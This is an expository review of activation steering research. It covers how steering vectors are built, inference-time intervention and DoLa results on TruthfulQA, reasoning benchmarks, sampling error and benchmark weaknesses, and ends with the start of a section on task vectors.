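# Activation steering as a way to raise reasoning, truthfulness and knowledge benchmark scores: the empirical record

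## What activation steering is and how its benchmark gains are measured

Activation steering changes a large language model's behavior by altering its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each prompt. The model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, stay the same. Researchers usually add one fixed vector (a list of numbers) to the activations at a chosen point in the network. They first used the technique to change the tone, topic or attitude of a model's text. Since 2023, many papers have reported that it also raises scores on tests of truthfulness, mathematics, logic and general knowledge. The size of the reported gains depends heavily on what the steered model is compared with.

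Researchers developed the method in 2022 and 2023. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) trained vectors that made a frozen GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, reproduce a chosen sentence almost perfectly. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) made a vector without training by subtracting a model's activations for "Hate" from its activations for "Love", and used it to turn hostile text affectionate. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) independently shifted activations towards truthful answers in *Inference-Time Intervention*.

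### The steering equation

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token to a vector. Each vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes an update from the current vector and adds it to that vector. Researchers call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. Within each layer, parallel units called attention heads carry information from one token position to another. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

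Steering inserts one extra step:

h ← h + αv

Here h is an activation, most often the residual stream at one layer and one token position; v is the steering vector, with as many entries as h (768 in the smallest GPT-2); and α is the steering strength. The arrow means that the sum replaces the old value. All later layers then work from the altered activation, so a single addition can change a whole answer. Setting α to zero leaves the model unchanged, and a negative α pushes the activation in the opposite direction.

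The equation doesn't specify where to add the vector or how large to make α. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) adds the vector at every token position after the user's prompt. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) intervenes only at the step that generates the first token of the answer. Li and colleagues steer the outputs of selected attention heads before these reach the residual stream. Panickssery and colleagues found that larger multipliers degraded open-ended text, which limits steering strength in practice. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) reports constant steering that ended in one word repeated over and over, which Xie addressed by reducing α as the answer grew longer.

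### Ways of obtaining the vector

The commonest recipe is the difference of means. A researcher collects N pairs of texts that differ in the property of interest, records the activation for each text, and averages the differences:

v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Panickssery and colleagues built their pairs from two-option questions. The two texts in a pair contain the same question and differ only in the answer letter at the end, so subtracting their activations cancels most of what the texts share. For reasoning, researchers often contrast activations under a prompt that asks for step-by-step working with activations under a prompt that asks for only the answer.

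Suppose the residual stream had only two entries. In one pair, the activation is (3, 1) for the text with the right answer and (1, 0) for the text with the wrong one, a difference of (2, 1). In another pair, the activations are (4, 5) and (2, 2), a difference of (2, 3). The average difference is v = (2, 2). If a new question produces h = (1, 4), steering with α = 0.5 gives (1, 4) + 0.5 × (2, 2) = (2, 5).

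Im and Li (2025) proved in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that this recipe minimizes the expected squared distance between a shifted "wrong" activation and its "right" partner. If d is the difference within a pair, that distance is E‖d − v‖² = E‖d‖² − 2v·E[d] + ‖v‖², which is smallest when v = E[d], the mean difference. In the example, v = (2, 2) leaves an average squared error of 1, whereas using the first pair's difference, (2, 1), leaves 2. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the vector that brings activations closest on average also produces the most correct answers.

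Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, instead take the first principal component of the paired differences, the direction along which they vary most. This can differ from the direction they have in common. For example, the differences (2, 1) and (2, 3) vary only in their second entry, so their first principal component is (0, 1), which lies 45 degrees from their mean, (2, 2). Im and Li raise this objection, and their experiments on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model support it. On questions about corrigibility (here, consenting to be modified), the principal-component vector reached 68%, compared with 90% for the difference of means. However, for some tasks Zou and colleagues reverse the sign of every second difference before computing the component. In the example, this gives (2, 1) and (−2, −3), which vary most along (1, 1), the same direction as the mean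 of the original differences. Im and Li's criticism therefore applies to the version without sign reversal.

Another option is to train a linear classifier, or probe, to separate activations for right answers from those for wrong ones, and to use its weights as v. Li and colleagues trained one probe per attention head. Because the weights give a direction but no natural length, they scaled the shift by the standard deviation of the activations along that direction. Im and Li found that a classifier vector of this kind pointed roughly the same way as the difference of means but was much shorter, and it scored 82% on the corrigibility questions.

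A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction, called an SAE feature, is a ready-made candidate for a steering vector, and people often label features by the texts that activate them. Adding α times a feature's direction to the residual stream is steering as the equation defines it. The hard part is choosing the feature. Xie looks for features that rank among the most active at the end of a prompt with worked examples but not without them. He and colleagues compare average feature activity under step-by-step and direct prompts on 1,000 GSM8K training questions. Both report that SAE features beat the difference of means on mathematics. By contrast, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes SAE steering in the wider literature as harder to evaluate, with no clear advantage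 in comparable settings.

Finally, one can search for v by gradient descent. Subramani and colleagues start from a random vector and, with the model's weights fixed, adjust it to maximise the probability that the model assigns to a target sentence. The same procedure works for any target that one can score, including correct answers, in which case steering closely resembles fine-tuning with very few parameters.

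### The idea of hidden ability

Turner and colleagues use the effects of prompting to argue that adding a constant vector could improve a model's performance. Telling a model to think step by step, or showing it a few solved problems, can raise its scores a great deal without giving it new information about the question, so the model must already have had some ability that a plain question failed to bring out. They suppose that models have more ability that prompting has not yet brought out, and call it an "elicitation overhang". Their own experiments covered topic, sentiment and toxicity, so the overhang was a hypothesis for mathematics and knowledge.

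On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Li and colleagues found that a probe reading LLaMA 7B's activations was 40 percentage points more accurate than the answers the model generated. The comparison somewhat favors the probe, because it is trained on labelled examples and only has to sort finished answers into true and false, where guessing scores 50%, while the model has to produce an answer itself.

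A gain from steering is also weaker evidence of hidden ability when the vector comes from optimisation, because the vector itself may supply the answer. Subramani and colleagues made GPT-2 recite sentences of up to 128 tokens with a single vector, which must have contained at least enough information to identify the sentence. A difference-of-means vector computed from generic prompts is far less able to supply an answer the model lacks.

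### The benchmarks

Apart from TruthfulQA, five benchmarks recur in the steering literature:

- GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, all grade-school word problems with a number as the answer.
- MATH has 5,000 test problems from high-school mathematics competitions; many papers use a subset of 500.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students, with two papers of 15 problems each year and whole-number answers from 0 to 999.
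- MMLU has four-option questions in 57 subjects across science, technology, the humanities and the social sciences.
- GPQA has four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry at graduate level; papers mostly use its 198-question Diamond subset.

Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU and GPQA and almost nothing on the mathematics sets. Early steering papers used tests like these to check for unwanted side effects. Panickssery and colleagues, for example, used ten questions from each MMLU subject to test whether steering for other behaviours had damaged general knowledge, and found little effect. Showing that steering improves a score requires a stricter comparison.

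### What to compare a gain with

The weakest baseline is direct answering, where the model gives its final answer with no working. Few-shot prompts put several solved examples before the question, and chain-of-thought prompts ask for the intermediate steps before the answer. Fine-tuning uses the labelled data to change the model's weights. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned on the same questions they used to build their steering vectors, and for three of seven behaviours, steering could push the fine-tuned model further in both directions.

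Steering with a random vector of the same magnitude tests whether the direction of v matters. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) and *Steering Awareness* (2025) both include this control. It matters most when the reference is the direct answer, because any disturbance that makes a model keep writing instead of answering immediately could raise its mathematics score. The comparison should also include simple changes of wording, which can substantially improve benchmark scores too, according to evidence cited in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026).

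He et al. report results for enough conditions to show how much the choice matters. They used GSM8K training data to select one or a few SAE features per model, then tested on the GSM8K test set. The table gives accuracies in per cent, and the last two columns are differences between accuracies.

| Model | Direct | Steered direct | Chain of thought | Steered chain of thought | Steered direct minus direct | Steered direct minus chain of thought |
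|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5 | 73.3 | 79.3 | 84.1 | +48.8 | −6.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7 | 88.8 | 96.1 | 96.5 | +42.1 | −7.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9 | 60.6 | 59.7 | 59.6 | +52.7 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5 | 60.0 | 61.1 | 62.5 | +25.5 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 82.8 | +65.6 | −4.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2 | 70.9 | 92.7 | 92.8 | +52.7 | −21.8 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, steering triples the direct-answer score and closes 89% of the gap between direct answers and chain of thought. It still scores six points below chain-of-thought prompting, but its answers are shorter, averaging 83 tokens against 234. Adding steering to chain of thought tests whether a vector elicits ability that a good prompt misses. This raises the score by 4.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 4.7 for Gemma-3-4B and under 1.5 for the other four models.

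Chain of thought, the stronger baseline, can also be faulty. On GPQA the same Llama model scored 28.7% when answering directly, 28.2% when steered and 20.7% with chain of thought. Steering therefore beat chain of thought by 7.5 points but did not improve on answering directly. Qwen3-4B's chains of thought on GPQA averaged 510 tokens with a standard deviation of only 12, which suggests a limit of about 512 tokens that would have cut off many chains before they reached an answer.

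### Sampling error

Some differences between scores come from chance alone. If a model has probability p of solving a randomly sampled benchmark problem, its score on that problem, 1 or 0, has variance p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent problems divides the variance by n, so the standard error of the accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 0.5/√n when p is near 0.5. That is about 1.4 percentage points for the 1,319 problems of GSM8K and about 9 points for 30 AIME problems. The usual 95% range, two standard errors either side, is roughly ±3 points on GSM8K and ±18 on AIME.

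*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* tested three SAE features by steering Gemma-3-12B with each in turn, an experiment the paper calls small-scale. On AIME, the unsteered model scored 26.7% (8 of 30 problems), and the steered versions scored 20.0% (6), 10.0% (3) and 26.7% (8). A change of two problems is well within the noise, and even the loss of five may not be a real effect. On GPQA, two of the same features cut the score from 37.9% to 13.6% and 20.2%. Both drops are several times the standard error of about 3.5 points.

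When the steered and unsteered models answer the same n problems, counting the answers that change gives a more precise estimate of the gain's standard error. If steering corrects r answers and breaks b, the gain is (r − b)/n and its standard error is about √(r + b)/n. On GSM8K, correcting 60 answers and breaking 40 gives a gain of 1.5 points with a standard error of 0.8, compared with about 1.9 if the two runs are treated as independent. Steering breaks answers often enough for these counts to matter. On items where the unsteered model already favoured the target answer, Im and Li found that the difference-of-means vector lowered the average probability of that answer for all seven behaviours, by between 7 and 53 points. The standard error also doesn't account for choosing the best of several settings. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), for example, reports the best accuracy over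 a grid of layers and strengths.

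## Inference-time intervention and the TruthfulQA benchmark

Li and colleagues designed inference-time intervention (ITI) to make language models answer questions more truthfully. In their best-known result, from 2023, ITI doubled the TruthfulQA score of Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA-7B. Developers have long since replaced the models in that experiment, but papers from 2025 and 2026 still use ITI as a baseline for new steering methods, and their results show how much of the original gain carries over to later models.

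### What TruthfulQA measures

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA* to provoke "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that a language model gives because such answers are common in its training text. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters answered that the mirror would shatter, while the largest version, with 175 billion, answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

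Lin and colleagues wrote TruthfulQA's questions to target the largest GPT-3 model. They dropped the questions that the model consistently answered correctly, which left 437, and then used that experience to write another 380 without testing them on the model. Low scores for models of that generation therefore partly result from how the questions were chosen. The best model in their tests, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave true answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person who could search the internet. Two outside researchers who checked samples of the benchmark disagreed with its reference answers on 6–7% of the questions they checked, so small differences between high scores mean little.

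An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would have a perfect truthfulness score. The benchmark therefore also scores whether an answer is informative, meaning that it reduces the uncertainty the question raises. Only 21% of the best model's answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 87% of the human participant's.

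TruthfulQA has a generation version and a multiple-choice version. In the generation version, the model writes its own answer and a judge labels it. Human judging is expensive, so Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on human labels to do the labeling, and it matched people's verdicts on 90–96% of answers from models it had not seen in training. In the multiple-choice version, the model assigns a probability to each reference answer separately, without seeing the others. On the MC1 score, a question counts as correct if the single true answer gets a higher probability than every false one. MC2 is the share of the total probability that falls on true answers.

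The main measure for ITI is the true-times-informative score, the percentage of true answers multiplied by the percentage of informative ones. A model with 60% true answers and 90% informative answers scores 54%, and a model that always declines to comment scores close to zero.

Lin and colleagues intended TruthfulQA only for zero-shot use, with none of its questions in the prompt or used for training. They suspected that few-shot scores would overstate how truthful a model is on real tasks. ITI takes its vectors from TruthfulQA answers, so its scores may be overstated in the same way, even when the test questions are held out.

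### How the intervention works

ITI alters 48 of the 1,024 attention heads in LLaMA-7B (32 heads in each of 32 layers). Li and colleagues choose these 48 by measuring how well each head's output separates true answers from false ones.

They start by pairing every TruthfulQA question with each of its reference answers, which gives 5,918 pairs, each with a label of true or false. They run the model on each pair and record every head's output at the last token, a vector of 128 numbers in LLaMA-7B. For each head they then train a probe:

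p = sigmoid(θ · x)

Here x is the head's output, θ is the list of weights learned in training, and p is the estimated probability that the answer is true. The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probes are trained on four fifths of the pairs and tested on the rest. Probes on many heads do no better than chance, but the best one, on a head in the 14th layer, reaches 83.3% accuracy.

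Inference-time intervention ranks the attention heads by how accurately a probe on each head's output separates true from false pairs, and keeps the top K. The direction for shifting a selected head's output can be either the probe's weights θ or the difference between the mean outputs for true and false pairs. The difference of means gave better results, so the main experiments use it, and the probes only select the heads. The method also measures σ, the standard deviation of the head's output along the chosen direction.

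While the model generates an answer, ITI changes the update that the attention heads of a layer make to the residual stream h:

h ← h + Σ Qᵢ(aᵢ + ασᵢθᵢ)

The sum runs over the heads in the layer. For head i, aᵢ is the normal output, θᵢ is now the chosen direction (zero for any head outside the top K), and the matrix Qᵢ maps the result to the dimension of the residual stream. Suppose a head's output along its truthful direction is usually about 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. With α = 15, ITI adds 15 × 0.1 = 1.5, which moves the output to 1.7, far outside its usual range. ITI makes the same addition at every token the model generates.

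The added terms don't depend on the question, so within each layer they sum to one constant vector, v = Σ Qᵢσᵢθᵢ. ITI is therefore ordinary steering applied at several layers at once. A developer can permanently store each layer's vector in its bias, a constant that the layer adds to its output, so the steered model takes no more computation to run than the original. Li and colleagues released a LLaMA-2-7B model edited this way.

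### Results on LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna

In the comparison on LLaMA-7B, every method used the same 5% of the questions, about 40, because a few-shot prompt has limited room. Fine-tuning pushed the model towards the true answers and away from the false ones, alternating with training on ordinary web text to protect its general ability. For Alpaca and Vicuna, two instruction-following models made from LLaMA-7B, Li and colleagues used two-fold cross-validation. They built the vectors on one half of the questions, tested on the other, and then swapped the halves.

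The table gives percentages, except in the last column, which shows the model's prediction error on web text (cross-entropy), where lower is better. The informativeness figures are approximate because they are the true-times-informative score divided by the truthfulness score.

| Condition | True × informative | True | Informative | MC1 | Error on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 | 31.6 | 97 | 25.7 | 2.16 |
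| + fine-tuning | 36.1 | 47.1 | 77 | 24.2 | 2.10 |
| + few-shot prompt | 49.5 | 49.5 | 100 | 32.5 | – |
| + ITI | 43.5 | 49.1 | 89 | 25.9 | 2.48 |
| + few-shot prompt and ITI | 51.4 | 53.5 | 96 | 32.5 | – |
| Alpaca | 32.5 | 32.7 | 99 | 27.8 | 2.56 |
| + ITI | 65.1 | 66.6 | 98 | 31.9 | 2.92 |
| Vicuna | 51.5 | 55.6 | 93 | 33.3 | 2.63 |
| + ITI | 74.0 | 88.6 | 84 | 38.9 | 3.36 |

On LLaMA-7B, ITI closed 68% of the gap in score between the plain question and the few-shot prompt (13 of 19 points), while fine-tuning closed 29%. The prompt and ITI produced true answers at about the same rate (49.5% and 49.1%), but the prompt scored higher because its answers stayed informative. Adding ITI to the prompt raised the score by a further 1.9 points, which is small given the standard error of about 1.7 points for a single score on 817 questions. Compared with the prompt alone, the combination was 4 points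 more truthful but less informative by about as much.

The multiple-choice score (MC1) barely moved, from 25.7% to 25.9%, while the few-shot prompt raised it to 32.5%. So the steered model wrote more true answers but was no more likely to rank a true reference answer above a false one. The vector may have mainly changed the kind of answer the model writes, for instance by making it deny or decline more often. With half of the questions available to build the vector and a higher strength, α = 20, MC1 rose by 3 points, to 28.8%.

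Alpaca gained 32.6 points, much more than LLaMA-7B. Extra data doesn't explain the difference, because LLaMA-7B gained only 11.8 points under the same two-fold procedure, slightly less than it had with 5% of the questions. The paper reports its largest gains on Alpaca and Vicuna, but it doesn't compare ITI with few-shot prompting on those models, and few-shot prompting beat ITI on LLaMA-7B.

All three models also became worse at predicting ordinary text. LLaMA-7B's error rose from 2.16 to 2.48, which means that the probability it gave the correct next token fell by 27% on (geometric) average. For Vicuna, that probability roughly halved.

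To check the automatic judge, Li and colleagues had people label LLaMA-7B's answers without knowing which came from the steered model. The judge slightly overrated truthfulness and slightly underrated informativeness, but it didn't appear to favor the steered answers.

### Direction, heads and strength

To test whether the direction of the shift matters, Li and colleagues steered LLaMA-7B along several directions, tuning α for each one and again using two-fold cross-validation. The unsteered model scored 30.5%, and a random direction gave 31.2%. Contrast-consistent search, which finds a direction from pairs of opposite answers without using the labels, gave 33.4%. The probe weights gave 34.8% and the difference of means 42.3%. Shifting the same heads in a random direction barely raised the score, so the gain depends on what separates true from false TruthfulQA answers in the model's activations.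 This comparison doesn't show whether that difference is truth itself or something that accompanies it in this benchmark, such as the style of the answers.

The choice of heads matters too. Steering every head gave at most 35.4%, 7 points below the result for the selected heads. Steering individual activation entries chosen from anywhere in the network brought truthfulness to 55.3%, but the combined score was only 39.2%, and the error on web text rose from 2.16 to 4.01.

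As α grows, the model answers "I have no comment" more often. Truthfulness keeps rising because this answer counts as true, but informativeness falls, so the combined score rises and then falls. Li and colleagues chose K = 48 and α = 15 after a sweep on 81 of the benchmark's own questions. They advise users to set α by weighing their concern about false answers against their need for useful ones. A gain in truthfulness reported without informativeness could reflect only more refusals.

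### Later models

The newer ITI results come from papers that propose their own method and include ITI for comparison. Researchers have little reason to tune a competing method carefully, so the figures may understate ITI's performance. *REAL*, a paper about choosing which parts of a model to steer, covers the most models. The table lists its MC1 scores for ITI as percentages, ordered by unsteered score.

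| Model | Unsteered | With ITI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.5 | 27.4 | +2.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 26.9 | 32.9 | +6.0 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 28.5 | 32.8 | +4.3 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 35.4 | 35.0 | −0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.6 | 36.7 | −1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5 | 30.7 | −8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.2 | 24.5 | −15.7 |

ITI raised the scores of the three models that started below 30% and lowered the scores of the four that started above 35%. In *REAL* (2025), the Qwen2.5 models had the highest starting scores and lost the most. MC2 scores follow the same pattern, except for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which rose from 57.1% to 58.6%. Seven models are too few to separate the effect of a high starting score from that of the model family, but the pattern suggests that ITI helps most when a model does badly on TruthfulQA.

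ITI's results on generated answers are more mixed. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026), ITI raised the true-times-informative score of Llama-3-8B from 46.2% to 53.2%, with truthfulness rising by almost 12 points and informativeness falling by 7. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, ITI lowered the score from 48.6% to 47.5%. Steering can still improve Gemma's score, since the paper's own method raised it to 67.8%, though it also lowered the model's MMLU score by about 3 points.

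*The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) tested ITI on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. ITI raised average truthfulness from 56.4% to 57.6% and informativeness from 25.6% to 27.8%. The baseline informativeness is far below the 97% that *Local Linearity* reports for Llama-3-8B. Differences between the models may explain part of the gap, but the judges probably also score by different standards, which makes results from different papers hard to compare.

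*Steering When Necessary* (2025) attributes ITI's weakness to applying the same shift to every answer, including those the model would have got right, which can turn some of them wrong. The paper's own method first checks whether an answer needs correcting. The paper also reports that the contrastive method of Panickssery and colleagues, which adds a vector to the residual stream instead of to selected heads, scored higher than ITI on TruthfulQA.

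### DoLa and its rerun

DoLa (decoding by contrasting layers) also raised TruthfulQA scores on LLaMA, and an independent team has tested it on many more models. It isn't activation steering in the strict sense, because it changes next-token probabilities, not activations. It needs no labelled answers.

DoLa is based on the idea that factual knowledge builds up in a model's later layers. At each step, it converts the residual stream at earlier layers into predictions of the next token and selects the layer whose prediction differs most from the final layer's. It discards tokens with very low probability in the final layer and scores each remaining token by the logarithm of the ratio of its final probability to its early probability. For the question about the mirror, suppose the final layer gives "seven" a probability of 0.4 and "nothing" 0.3, while the early layer gives them 0.4 and 0.05.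 The ratios are 1 and 6, so DoLa picks "nothing", although the model would otherwise have picked "seven".

DoLa's developers reported results only for the first generation of LLaMA models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested it on ten models from seven families. They used the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA because the generation version needs GPT-3 judge models that OpenAI no longer offers. They also used FACTOR, which tests whether a model gives the factually correct continuation of a news text a higher probability than the false ones. For each model, they searched over ranges of layers and probability thresholds and reported the setting with the best MC1 or FACTOR score, which favors DoLa. The table shows accuracy in percent without and with DoLa.

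| Model | MC1 | MC2 | FACTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 26 → 32 | 41 → 52 | 58 → 63 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 23 → 26 | 37 → 52 | 51 → 48 |
| Llama-2-7B | 29 → 29 | 43 → 44 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 → 32 | 49 → 49 | 76 → 76 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 32 → 32 | 48 → 48 | 76 → 76 |
| OLMo-7B | 25 → 25 | 40 → 40 | 67 → 67 |
| Qwen2-7B | 39 → 37 | 58 → 51 | 69 → 68 |
| Llama-2-70B | 37 → 34 | 54 → 54 | 83 → 82 |
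| Llama-3-70B | 35 → 35 | 56 → 56 | 85 → 86 |
| Qwen2-72B | 44 → 39 | 63 → 46 | 82 → 82 |

DoLa helped LLaMA-7B on both tests and Pythia on TruthfulQA. Five of the other models hardly changed, and both Qwen models and Llama-2-70B got worse on at least one TruthfulQA score even at their best setting. As with ITI in *REAL*, the models that improved had low baseline scores, although OLMo started almost as low and did not improve.

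The rerun also revealed an error in the original scoring. A multiple-choice score adds up the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, but DoLa's developers added up raw log-ratios without first converting them into probabilities. Log-probabilities are never above zero, whereas raw log-ratios can be positive, so extra tokens can raise an answer's total. For example, an answer of eight tokens with a log-ratio of 1 each totals 8 and beats an answer of three tokens with 1.5 each, which totals 4.5, only because it is longer. After Da Silva and colleagues corrected the calculation, LLaMA-7B's gain on MC2 fell from 23 points to 11. The MC1 and FACTOR results hardly changed, so the error accounts for only part of the original gain.

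They also examined why the method fails on most models. In the four models they plot, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers stay low through the early layers and then jump at the same layer. An early layer therefore gives little information about which answer is right, so contrasting it with the last layer adds little.

### Guessing TruthfulQA answers from their form

Even if a gain on TruthfulQA appears across models, it shows greater truthfulness only if the benchmark measures truthfulness. Writing as TurnTrout, Alex Turner (2025) reported in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The benchmark's false answers are often paraphrases of one another, so a model that sees all the options can rule out those that mean the same thing or pick the one that differs from the rest.

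In response, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), two of whom had written the original benchmark, released a binary version in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*. It pairs one true answer with one false answer of similar length and format. They found that models performed very similarly on both versions and concluded that the older scores are probably valid. They also argue that if the extra options gave useful hints, capable models would do better with them, but nearly all models did better on the binary version. That argument is weak because guessing alone scores 50% with two options and about 20% with five or six.

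These tricks don't affect the MC1 scores for ITI, because the model assigns a probability to each answer separately. Cues within a single answer are more of a problem, and the binary version still contains them. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) describes every answer by six features of its form: whether it opens with a negation, number of negations, amount of hedging, length in words, average token length and variety of vocabulary. A simple classifier given only these six numbers, without the question, tells true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time, or 62.5% without the negation count. The paper points out that negation is often the right response to a question about a misconception, so the cue is not simply a mistake in the benchmark.

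The bias matters for ITI because the method's probes and vectors come from the same kind of answers. If true answers contain more denials, the vector from false to true answers will partly point towards denial. A model that denies more will score higher on a benchmark of misconceptions, even if it has become no better at telling true claims from false ones.

Namjoo and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the internal representations of nine models, using the TruthfulQA answers, and tested them on 131 new pairs of answers about misconceptions. They reversed the benchmark's cues in these pairs, so that the false answer contained the negation and hedging and the true one was a short, plain statement. Five of the nine classifiers scored below chance (50%). The one for Llama-3.2-3B scored 26.7%, which rose to 45.0% when they trained it on a cleaned set of 476 pairs with most of the cues removed.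 On ordinary factual questions without the reversal, the classifiers trained on the full benchmark scored between 53% and 68%. None of these experiments steered a model, but they show that a linear direction learned from TruthfulQA can follow the form of an answer more closely than its truth.

In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) are less worried about guessing. They gave three strong models only the answer options and asked them to choose one and reconstruct the question. The models chose correctly on 83% of the TruthfulQA items, but in most of those cases they also worked out the question, which Balepur and colleagues don't count as cheating. Only 6% of the items had a correct choice without a matching question. This test looks for shortcuts that a capable model uses on purpose. A steering vector can pick up a statistical cue such as negation without such reasoning,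 so the 6% figure doesn't rule out the problem for ITI.

They also searched the web for the benchmark's items and found exact or near-exact copies of 47% of them. A model may have seen those items, with their answers, in training. The true share could be higher, since their automatic search missed many copies that human annotators found. Ten recent models were no more accurate on the items that appear online (76%) than on the rest (78%), so there is no sign that memorized answers inflate TruthfulQA scores. A steering gain is measured on the same model and the same items, so online copies would distort it only if steering brought out memorized answers.

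The benchmark has also lost some of its original purpose. In 2021, larger models were less truthful on it. By 2025, according to Evans and colleagues, this trend had disappeared even among base models, and the most capable models often had the highest scores. They also note that base models score well below chat models of similar general ability, which suggests that post-training already supplies much of the truthfulness that ITI was meant to add.

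### Tests outside TruthfulQA

If a direction represents truth, it should also help on other tests of knowledge. Li and colleagues applied their LLaMA-7B vectors, without further tuning, to Natural Questions (real Google queries), TriviaQA and MMLU. For each question in the first two, they had GPT-4 write a plausible false answer, then measured how often LLaMA-7B gave the true answer a higher probability. This score rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA. Accuracy on MMLU rose from 35.7% to 40.2%, which they attributed to its similarity in format to TruthfulQA.

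These gains are small, but they are the best evidence that the vector captures more than the style of TruthfulQA answers. The 4.7-point gain on Natural Questions, measured on 3,610 questions, is several times the standard error. However, the model only had to choose between given answers, which is easier than producing the right one.

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, from the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 to Qwen2.5-7B, 500 TriviaQA questions. For each model, they built a vector from the difference between its activations on right and wrong answers, then steered with it at six strengths between −3 and +3 standard deviations. Steering corrected none of the wrong answers in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

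That result is weaker evidence against ITI than it looks. Roy and colleagues shifted the residual stream at only one layer, and only at the position just before the answer, while ITI shifts dozens of heads by 15 standard deviations at every token. If their shift had changed many answers, a few would probably have become correct by chance, so the fact that none did may mean that the shift was too small to change much. They acknowledge that a different intervention might succeed.

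They also found that activations may not reveal as much hidden knowledge as probes suggest. In the five models with at least 410 million parameters, the probability a model gave to its own answer predicted whether it was right better than a probe on the model's activations did. For Qwen2.5-7B, this confidence measure scored 0.752 and the probe scored 0.671, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

*Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests ITI on Qwen3.5-9B, the newest model on which any of these papers tests the method. The paper studies requests that rest on a false claim, such as one to summarize Einstein's Nobel speech about relativity, when his prize was for other work. Models usually correct such a claim when they see it alone but often accept it within a task. The test set has 134 claims that Qwen3.5-9B corrected when it saw them alone but accepted within a task,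 so the unsteered model scores 0% by construction.

ITI raised the correction rate from zero to 12.7%. Adding an instruction to check facts raised it to 20.5% without extra data or tuning, and DoLa reached 34.3% but took more than twice as long to run. Because the starting score is zero, any change to the model can only raise it. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues steered with a random vector at one layer and got 10%, so most of ITI's 12.7% may come from disturbance alone. Their own vector, the difference of means between matched requests with and without the task, reached 58.2%, which shows that steering with a vector built for the purpose can recover the missing corrections. However, the same vector cut accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 77.6% to 61.0%.

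They ran the same 134 requests on Llama-3.1-8B, which had not been used to select them. The model corrected 39.6% of the requests without ITI or the instruction, 20.1% with ITI, and 38.1% with the instruction. ITI also made the model repeat itself far more and lowered its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 21.4% to 10.0%, about chance level for ten options.

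## Function vectors and task vectors as a substitute for examples in the prompt

A language model given the prompt "Japan → Tokyo, Chile → Santiago, Egypt →" usually answers "Cairo", although nothing in the prompt names the task. Researchers call this in-context learning. In 2023, two groups independently found that a model's activations on such a prompt contain a compact representation of the task. When they inserted this representation into the model's activations on the prompt "Egypt →" alone, the model often answered as if it had seen the examples.

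A task vector or function vector specifies which operation to carry out, and the model has to find the answer itself, whereas the vectors used in inference-time intervention push every answer in one direction. Task and function vectors are therefore a natural way to test whether steering brings out ability that a plain prompt misses. A 2025 rerun on up to 36 models found that these vectors work well on some models and hardly at all on others.

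### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that a model handles a few-shot prompt in two stages. The lower layers compress the examples S into a vector θ, and the upper layers apply θ to the query x:

T([S, x]) = f(x; θ(S))

Here T is the model's output on the whole prompt, and f is the computation in the upper layers. In a normal run, every layer can read both the examples and the query, so Hendel and colleagues had to separate the two stages artificially.

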